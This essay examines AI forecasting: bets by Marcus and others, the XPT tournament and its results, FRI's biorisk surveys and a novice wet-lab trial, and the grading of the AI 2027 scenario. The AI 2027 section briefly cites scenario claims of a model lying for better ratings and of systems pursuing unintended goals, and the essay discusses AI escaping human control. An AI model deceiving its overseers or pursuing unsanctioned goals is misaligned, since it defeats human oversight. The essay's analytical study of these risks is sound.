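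Marcus still doesn't expect AGI in 2026 or 2027. In a 2026 interview with the software company Antithesis, *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he argued that language models will not reach AGI unless developers combine them with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and logic. He also argued that the leading companies have quietly started doing this. The bet covers AI systems of any design, so Marcus could lose it and still maintain that he was right about pure language models.

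### Offers that Elon Musk ignored

Marcus has also offered bets to Elon Musk, who never accepted them. In 2022 Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. The next day, Marcus repeated an offer to bet against this in an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) raised the stakes from an initial $100,000 in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, which listed five conditions for deciding who had won.

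Two years later, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any individual human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that he was wrong. Marcus's post *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* reports that the investor Damion Hankejh proposed raising the stake to $10 million. Musk didn't reply, and Marcus wrote in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that this was no surprise. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts the 2025 forecast as a miss.

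Musk's silence is only weak evidence that he lacked confidence in his forecast, because he had other reasons to ignore the offers. The sums were trivial to him, his opponent had drafted the conditions, and accepting would have given a critic publicity. Suppose he would have accepted with a probability of 10% if he fully believed his forecast and 2% if he didn't. His silence would then be 98% likely if he didn't believe it and 90% likely if he did, a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.

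The offers are also weak evidence of Marcus's confidence, because he risks little by making an offer that will almost certainly be ignored. Some skeptics make offers mainly to get people to listen. The writer Freddie deBoer challenged Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, to a three-year wager, and explained in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* that nothing else made people take skepticism seriously.

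Barnett and Besiroglu took a risk by opening their offer to anyone, but only two people accepted it, even though many on the forum expected AGI soon. One reader wondered whether the others believed what they said. Barnett thought most of them hadn't noticed how easy the milestones were. The terms were also unattractive. Helm-Burger stood to gain $500 on a $1,500 stake over almost eight years, a return of less than 4% a year even if he was certain to win.

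### What a lost capability bet leaves open

For AI to cause a catastrophe by escaping human control, it must become capable enough, and people must then fail to keep it safe. A skeptic can doubt either part. If a skeptic loses a bet on exams or benchmarks, that weakens the claim that AI can't become capable enough, but it provides almost no evidence about whether capable AI would be safe.

How much a skeptic's estimate of AI risk rises after losing bets about capabilities depends on how dangerous she thinks capable AI would be. Suppose a hypothetical skeptic gives a 20% chance to AI becoming capable enough this century and a 1% chance to catastrophe if it does, for a total risk of 0.2%. If lost bets persuade her to raise the 20% to 80%, the total rises to 0.8%. A second skeptic also starts at 20% for capability but gives a 30% chance to catastrophe if AI becomes capable enough, so the same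 change raises his total from 6% to 24%. Both totals quadruple, but the first skeptic can still reasonably dismiss the danger, while the second has lost his main reason for doing so.

Barnett resembles the first skeptic. He lost a bet against fast progress, made another in favour of it, and moved his forecast for a transformed world more than 20 years earlier. He still rejects the case for doom, as his 2025 essay with Erdil and Besiroglu shows. These positions are consistent because his objection concerns what capable AI would do. His concession also left open when AI would be capable enough to reshape the economy, since he had always thought it could do well on benchmarks long before then.

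Marcus and Brundage disagree about what AI will be able to do, but their views on its dangers are closer. Brundage expects very rapid progress and wants "brakes" on it, while Marcus worries about rapid progress if alignment doesn't keep up. If AI completes eight tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will lose the bet and have more reason to worry. If he wins, Brundage will have more time to prepare. Neither result would show whether the alignment problem is hard.

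Caplan accepted that GPT-4 had proved him wrong about exams, but he still scoffed at the idea of AI-driven doom in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. He also made a bet about AI's wider effects with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. The bet favours Caplan if he puts the chance of such a year below about 17%. It bears more directly on the dispute about catastrophe than an economics exam does, but Karnofsky would win the same $5,000 after an unprecedented boom as after a collapse.

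## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its first results

The bets on exams and benchmarks involved too few people and results to show who forecasts well. In 2022 FRI ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). FRI wanted to know whether people with opposing views on catastrophic risk could persuade each other, and whether people who forecast the next few years accurately hold different views about the rest of the century from those who forecast less accurately.

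### Four months of argument

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions, and 89 were experts on AI or on other threats such as nuclear weapons and pandemics. Participants first made forecasts alone. FRI then had them debate online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Next, it merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and participants debated again and submitted new individual forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results to weigh the benefits of research against its dangers, participants debated 59 questions and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

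FRI rewarded accurate forecasts and gave prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For dates after 2030, it rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers, because it couldn't wait for the results.

FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. The table gives the median probabilities that AI would cause each, from a summary FRI wrote with Rose Hadshar. About 30 AI experts answered these questions.

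| AI causes | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

For 2100, the experts' estimate is about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction and 5.6 times for catastrophe. The summary's text gives "around four times" for catastrophe, which doesn't match its table. Neither definition covers a future in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its affairs, which many people who fear advanced AI would count as an existential catastrophe.

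Much of the argument about extinction concerned the logistics of killing everyone. Skeptical participants argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Others replied that an AI could use engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons or technologies not yet invented, and might need to succeed only once. The teams also disagreed about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive within the forecast period. Some cited the poor record of past forecasts of advanced AI, and others answered that recent progress had been faster than predicted.

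Superforecasters wanted more work on AI despite the low probabilities they gave to its risks. They gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, almost twice their figure for AI. But when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the various risks, both they and the experts gave AI the largest share.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite the incentives to share good arguments. They consider this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and the distant deadlines protected them from embarrassment.

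### What participants complained about

Some participants blamed the tournament's design. Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he dealt with, though they were only a small fraction of the total. He thought 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly, and would have preferred to focus on cruxes such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

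Other participants commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. He said his team felt like a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that people could settle such complex questions in comment threads, and had wanted to set up calls. Elsewhere, participants reported careless answers, including forecasts that gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible.

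The experts were also an unusual group, so their 3% is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. According to the same comments, 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and one commenter suggested that those who stayed were especially open to unorthodox ideas. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about existential risk is common in that movement.

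In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in a million") gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A commenter asked whether the high figures for AI were also an artefact of the answer format. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but thought it mattered less for tournament participants because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters were more fluent in probabilities. The commenter fairly replied that an effect much smaller than a factor of a million could still be very large. As for the complaint about depth, FRI followed the tournament with the smaller study of 22 people, which dealt only with AI.

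### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The total of 172 presumably counts each deadline as a separate question. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results, which cover bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on four AI questions. The last column shows the likelihood ratio in the experts' favour, which is the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'. QuALITY tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages of text.

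| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The experts' 8.6% for an olympiad gold is close to the 8% that Paul Christiano had given a few months earlier, on terms he set himself. Superforecasters also underestimated training costs. *The Extinction Tournament* points out that their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, but by 2023 a leak had put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million.

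*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters from the forecasting company Hypermind and AI experts both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, the superforecasters by the widest margin. Machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but the superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. The best-calibrated forecasts came from the Metaculus crowd and from Steinhardt himself. This makes it less likely that the XPT result was a fluke, but the two results are not fully independent because the contests overlapped in time and shared a benchmark.

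Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, experts more so than superforecasters. FRI reports that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

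Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily explain. However, the experts did better than the superforecasters on the AI benchmarks and worse on the two climate technologies. Both groups clearly beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants.

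Individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. FRI explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Someone who gave a nuclear attack a 2% chance would therefore score slightly worse than a rule that always predicts no attack, even if 2% was the right estimate. The no-change rule would have failed on the questions about AI benchmarks, where scores rose a lot, but there were too few of those questions to worsen its average much.

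The median of participants' forecasts did about one standard deviation better than individuals. People make errors in both directions, and many of these cancel out in the median. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat extrapolating the trend. Taking a median can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares, and on AI most participants were wrong in the same direction.

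### Whether accurate forecasters worry more or less

In the tournament's most important result so far, FRI found no statistically significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. These results therefore don't support claims that the best forecasters are worried about AI or that they aren't. FRI concludes that short-run accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose views on long-term risk to trust.

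Skill and beliefs about risk may still be related, because scores on 38 questions mix skill with luck, and luck hides correlations. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and estimates of AI risk is a substantial 0.4. If lasting differences in skill explain only 10% of the variation in scores, FRI should expect to observe a correlation of about 0.4 × √0.1, or 0.13. With 169 participants, chance alone produces correlations between about −0.15 and 0.15, so FRI could easily have missed the relationship.

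The 10% is an assumption, but there are good reasons to think the scores were noisy. When an unlikely event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and a forecast of 4% gets 0.0016, so the question barely separates two forecasters even though one considers the event four times as likely. The AI questions separate people better, but they aren't independent. Improvements in the same language models raised the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and later helped to win the olympiad gold, so a person who expected fast progress would have looked good on all four. Combining the topics adds more noise, because somebody who was right about AI but much too hopeful about hydrogen could end up with an average score.

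A better test would compare accuracy on the AI questions alone with beliefs about AI risk. But even this might reveal little, because the two sides hadn't disagreed much about the near future. In its report on the tournament, FRI found that the participants most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators. Karger and colleagues likewise found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

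The comparison between experts and superforecasters seems more promising, because those two groups did give different probabilities. The four ratios in the table multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, which would be strong evidence if the four results were independent. If they all reflect a single surprise about language models, the evidence is closer to 2 or 4 to 1. In that case, a reader who had trusted both groups equally on AI progress should now trust the experts more, but not overwhelmingly.

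As with the lost capability bets, even 65 to 1 would be evidence about the speed of AI progress rather than its dangers. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI, which it defined roughly as AI that can cheaply replace human labour, exists by 2070. FRI and Hadshar report that among the superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was then 1%, up from 0.225% for AI-caused extinction without the assumption. So a typical superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 would still be at only 1%. The experts who answered gave 2% without any assumption about AGI, and 6% with it. (The question with the assumption asked about extinction from any cause, so the 1% may overstate the risk from AI.)

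By these figures, most of the disagreement concerns what would happen after AGI arrives. None of the 38 results bears directly on that.

### How views have moved since 2022

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, FRI asked a few participants whether they wanted to change their forecasts, and *The Extinction Tournament* reports that most of them didn't. Forecasters on Metaculus, by contrast, raised their probability of an AI catastrophe from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later. Some of that rise could reflect changes in who was forecasting, since anyone can join the site.

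FRI now measures updating more systematically with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it launched in June 2025 and plans to run for three years. Each month it surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and the general public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. That is far less than the dozens of hours people spent on the tournament, but FRI can ask the same people the same question again and see whose answers have changed.

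In an early question, FRI asked panelists to predict how the panel would later describe the pace of AI progress, but it first reported their answers as if they were probabilities of the scenarios. Readers noticed the error, and FRI corrected both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The two readings can differ a lot. For example, someone who is 70% sure that progress will be moderate may expect nearly every panelist to describe it that way when the time comes.

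According to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, experts and superforecasters forecast similar levels of progress on most questions, but their written explanations show that panel members disagree deeply about the reasons. Some attribute the rapid building of data centres to a bubble, while others expect AI agents to let companies earn much more without hiring more people. FRI doesn't appear to have published a scoring of the panel's resolved questions, but one question from spring 2026 that is still open is already informative. It concerns the "time horizon" calculated by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it completes at a given success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April,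 the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so about five-sixths of the rise that experts had expected by the end of the year had already happened.

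The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the first repeat of a question from the panel's opening survey. Panelists used Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by impact, to estimate how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("technology of the century"), agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average changed little, from 7.18 to 7.25.

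Superforecasters moved almost twice as far as experts and nearly caught up with them. In 2025, the largest group of superforecasters considered "technology of the decade" the most likely outcome, and nine months later the largest group chose "technology of the century". The averages don't show that individual participants moved in both directions. Over those nine months of rapid progress, 15% raised their expectations of AI by more than one level and 11% lowered them by more than one.

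Despite the report's title, the change in AGI timelines is harder to measure, because FRI did not present its AGI question as a repeat. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The definition requires a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Multiplying these medians gives superforecasters roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. After the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster had given only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The earlier definition was stricter because it also covered physical work, and the participants were different, but the gap is so large that some of it probably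 reflects a real change in timelines.

The June report includes no estimates of the probability of catastrophe, so we can't yet tell whether those moved as well. A high level on Silver's scale is no substitute, because AI could become as important as agriculture by curing diseases or by causing a disaster. When FRI asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected it to be somewhat or very positive, but people who expect a positive effect can still see a small probability of catastrophe. To learn whether shorter timelines raise people's estimates of risk, FRI would need to ask the same panelists for a probability of catastrophe at least twice.

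### The questions due in 2030

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. FRI lists these among them:

- whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists
- the date of the first publicly known advanced AI
- US spending on computer research and development
- labour force participation in the OECD countries
- the share of US GDP that comes from software and information services
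- global temperature, the cost of green hydrogen, the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air, and the share of electricity from solar and wind
- the number of international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths
- whether the use of a nuclear weapon causes significant casualties

Bostrom's verdict could separate the groups most clearly. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1 (99% to 91%). Naming Bostrom as the judge settles who will decide whether AGI exists, but it also means that the forecasts partly reflect how people expected him to judge.

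The economic questions may prove more useful, because some skeptics doubt that AI will change much outside the laboratory, which can be checked against data on labour force participation and GDP. The forecasts of catastrophe by 2030 will be almost useless for comparing the groups. Experts gave AI a 0.35% chance of causing a catastrophe by then and superforecasters gave 0.01%, so if none occurs, the result will favour the superforecasters by about 1.003 to 1.

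## Forecasts of biological risk that depend on a measured capability

Unlike the tournament, a 2025 FRI study asked how likely a deadly epidemic would be if AI reached certain levels of ability. People could soon check whether AI had reached those levels.

### The survey

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. ("LLM" stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Participants first estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave conditional forecasts for 13 scenarios in which language models had reached a stated capability. The median expert's forecasts included these:

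| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports similar results for the generalists. More than half of the experts had worked on both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had doctorates. However, the institute invited about 1,500 experts and told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. The 3% who finished were probably more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues, and perhaps more worried about it.

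Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their most capable models proprietary and stop users from getting around the restrictions on them. Major economies would require firms that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. The median forecasts imply that these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk in the influenza scenario. Some summaries of the study put the two figures side by side, wrongly treating the 0.4% as a forecast of what the safeguards would achieve after AI had matched the virologists on the test.

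### A condition met years early

The troubleshooting test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks about practical problems in virology experiments. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge relevant to the risk, rather than the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. FRI's condition was that AI would match the best of five virologist teams on the VCT.

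The median survey participant expected AI to match the top team after 2030. TIME reported that the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, and that Seth Donoughe, a scientist at the pandemic prevention nonprofit SecureBio, was already testing AI systems for this ability without the participants' knowledge. In April 2025, SecureBio and FRI found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team. FRI thought that AI had probably also met a second condition, on long-form questions about biological threats.

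The median forecast was therefore wrong by more than five years, a larger error than most in the 2022 tournament. The measurement was not fully independent of the study, since Donoughe was an author of the study. FRI had asked participants to imagine a test in the first quarter of 2026, but the difference in dates hardly matters, since a model that could match the virologists in April 2025 could take the same test again a year later.

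### What the forecasters' own numbers imply

Consider a forecaster who gave the two median answers. Her 0.3% had to be an average of the risk if AI met the condition and the risk if it didn't, weighted by how likely she thought each case was. If *p* is her probability that AI would meet the condition by early 2026, and *r* is the risk if it didn't, then:

0.3% = *p* × 1.5% + (1 − *p*) × *r*

If *p* was 10%, *r* was about 0.17%. She couldn't consistently have put *p* above 20%, because *r* would then be negative. Someone who expected AI to match the virologists after 2030 would have chosen a low *p*, so the two answers are consistent.

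Once AI meets the condition, the second term becomes zero. If she has learned nothing else, her forecast should now be 1.5%. For an epidemic that kills exactly 100,000 people, that raises expected deaths in 2028 from 300 to 1,500.

She will also have learned other things, some of which could justify a lower number. She might look at o3, find it less impressive than the AI she had imagined, and conclude that the test was easier than she thought. She might also believe that safeguards have improved since the survey. But if she stays at 0.3% without a reason of this kind, she never really believed her conditional forecast.

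The outcome in 2028 will do little to settle which estimate was better. If no such epidemic occurs, the result will favour 0.3% over 1.5% by only about 1.01 to 1. An epidemic would favour 1.5% by 5 to 1, but one is very unlikely under either estimate.

### Whether participants accepted the higher risk

TIME reported in July 2025 that FRI planned to survey the same experts again, to see whether their estimates had risen as they had said they would. FRI expected this to take months. No published results have turned up, so it is not publicly known whether the participants raised their estimates to 1.5%.

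*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes the closest substitute, a later FRI survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The survey began after August 2025, several months after SecureBio and FRI announced the o3 result. The median forecast for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, even though this survey counted an outbreak if it killed 100,000 people or caused $1 trillion in damage. A quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less, and three-quarters gave 1% or less.

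So at least three-quarters of this group were below the number the earlier experts had said they would reach. That doesn't prove anyone was inconsistent, because FRI doesn't present the survey as a repeat of the first one, and people who had never agreed to 1.5% didn't have to adopt it. Some may not have known about the o3 result or considered it when they answered. Still, if the first group's conditional forecast had reflected a widely shared view, the second group's starting point should have been well above 0.3%.

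### A laboratory trial with novices

The later survey accompanied an experiment on whether language models help beginners with real laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. In one group, 76 people could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

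Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 people with language models and 76 without them worked alone on five tasks that represent the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the work didn't know which group it came from. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues had chosen completion of three core tasks as their main measure. Four people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

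People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues used a statistical model to combine the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the completion numbers, so it deserves less weight than a result on the measure they had fixed in advance.

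The trial by Hong and colleagues was also too small to rule out a substantial effect on the core tasks. Given the internet group's success rate, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models had doubled the odds of success.

### Forecasts made before the results

Parry and colleagues asked their 77 respondents to predict the trial's main result before anyone told them what it was. Hong and colleagues had also made assumptions about success rates to decide how many participants they needed. The last column shows the success rate with models divided by the rate without them.

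| Forecast or result | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Assumption in the trial's design | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Forecasters expected too much of both the beginners and the AI in this case, though they had repeatedly underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks. Someone who had responded to the benchmark results by raising every forecast about AI would have done worse on this question.

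Parry and colleagues conclude that superforecasters were the most accurate group and virologists the least. This is true for the success rates, though the samples were small and the differences between groups were noisy. The virologists' forecasts look better on how much the models would help. Their medians imply that models would make success 1.3 times as likely, and Hong and colleagues later used a statistical model to estimate a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The virologists seem to have overestimated beginners in general more than they overestimated AI.

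Three months after the first survey, FRI told respondents the trial's result and asked them again how likely an outbreak was in 2028. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 respondents who had predicted the trial's result best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

This kind of follow-up, which the first study lacks, shows that forecasters do revise their estimates when a laboratory result surprises them, though nearly half made no change. That can be reasonable for somebody who had expected models to help beginners but thought that beginners contributed little to the total risk. Parry and colleagues' definition of a human-caused outbreak includes laboratory accidents, which could happen without any beginner using a chatbot.

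FRI also asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, the median respondent would put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, the figure would be 1.3%. Respondents expected lower success rates, with median forecasts for the group with models of 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. No result from a repeat has turned up, so these forecasts remain untested.

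### From a test score to an epidemic

A test score measures how well a model answers well-posed questions. In a laboratory trial, a person has to work out what to ask, notice wrong answers and do the work by hand. An epidemic also requires a dangerous pathogen, either an accident or someone who intends harm, and a failure to contain the spread.

Hong and colleagues suggest that high scores didn't translate into laboratory success because experts write the test questions in technical language, while beginners may not know what to ask or how to recognize a bad answer. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Scale AI describes a similar problem in a computer-based study, where the best model working alone often beat non-experts using models.

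The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. It was harder in other ways, because participants had only eight weeks and could not study at home or ask anyone for help. The trial also did not measure how much the same models help trained biologists, who might get much more out of them.

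These differences help explain an oddity in FRI's first study. The median expert gave a higher risk if AI matched virologists on a test (1.5%) than if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus (1.25%). The second condition is much closer to an epidemic, so one would expect it to raise the risk more. In the later survey, respondents gave 1.3% if half of the trial's participants succeeded. That is close to the first study's 1.25%, so the forecast tied to the test looks out of place. Perhaps the experts pictured an AI that was far more capable in every way, because they didn't expect such a score until the 2030s.

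The trial therefore gives a participant in the first study a good reason to settle on a forecast below 1.5%. The beginners had access to the model that met the condition, and it didn't clearly help them finish. If the risk rose in proportion to success on the core tasks, the estimate of 1.32 would raise the risk from 0.3% to about 0.4%, and the top of the interval would raise it to 0.7%. That is a strong assumption, because models that encourage users could also lead more people to try. The result also applies to models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question.

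The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since tried to make repeated questioning easier by replacing the human panel with AI models. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes FRI's dashboard, launched in September, on which four leading models forecast human-caused epidemics and other disasters. Some of their forecasts are conditional on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For example, the models raised their probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 by 42% when they assumed that the top score in March 2027 would be at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts.

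FRI can check in March whether the score is that high and whether the forecasts have risen as predicted. But the panel always consists of the highest-scoring eligible models, so a jump in the index will probably bring in new members. FRI can rule out the change in membership as the cause of a difference in forecasts only if it also puts the question to the original four models.

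## The AI 2027 scenario and its grading

FRI's biology survey tied the risk of an epidemic to a single measurable ability. *AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues in April 2025, sets out a much longer chain of events, with dates. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, automates AI research and builds a superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one of the story's two endings, AI wipes out humanity.

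Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the scenario. In a 2021 scenario, he foresaw US controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs. He considers AI 2027 more speculative because, after about two years of fairly ordinary progress, it tries to describe an explosion in AI ability. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 51* lists the stages of that explosion as a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher and a superintelligent AI researcher, each of which speeds up research more than the last.

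In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), his co-author Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster, defended the scenario's detail. He said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are useful even if a particular one is unlikely.

### Six claims and their results

Some of the scenario's claims are much easier to check than others.

| Claim | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
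| The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, reaches 85% by mid-2025 | Measured quantity | 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualized revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | Measured quantity | About $20 billion |
| AI "personal assistants" appear in mid-2025 but struggle to find wide use | Event | Happened |
| China consolidates its AI projects by mid-2026 | Event | No sign of it by August 2026 |
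| In a few rigged demonstrations, a model lies to get better ratings | Motive | No explicit grade from the authors |
| Systems built in 2027 pursue goals that their developers never intended | Motive | Not yet testable |

The authors did comment on the related claim that by late 2025 deployed models would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. They named the "MechaHitler" episode involving xAI's chatbot Grok as a possible counterexample, but couldn't decide how much it counted because users had prompted some of the behaviour.

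### How the authors calculated the pace

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) came out in February and covers events up to the end of 2025. For each measured quantity, the authors estimated a "pace of progress", which is 1 if the quantity changed as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 if it changed half as fast.

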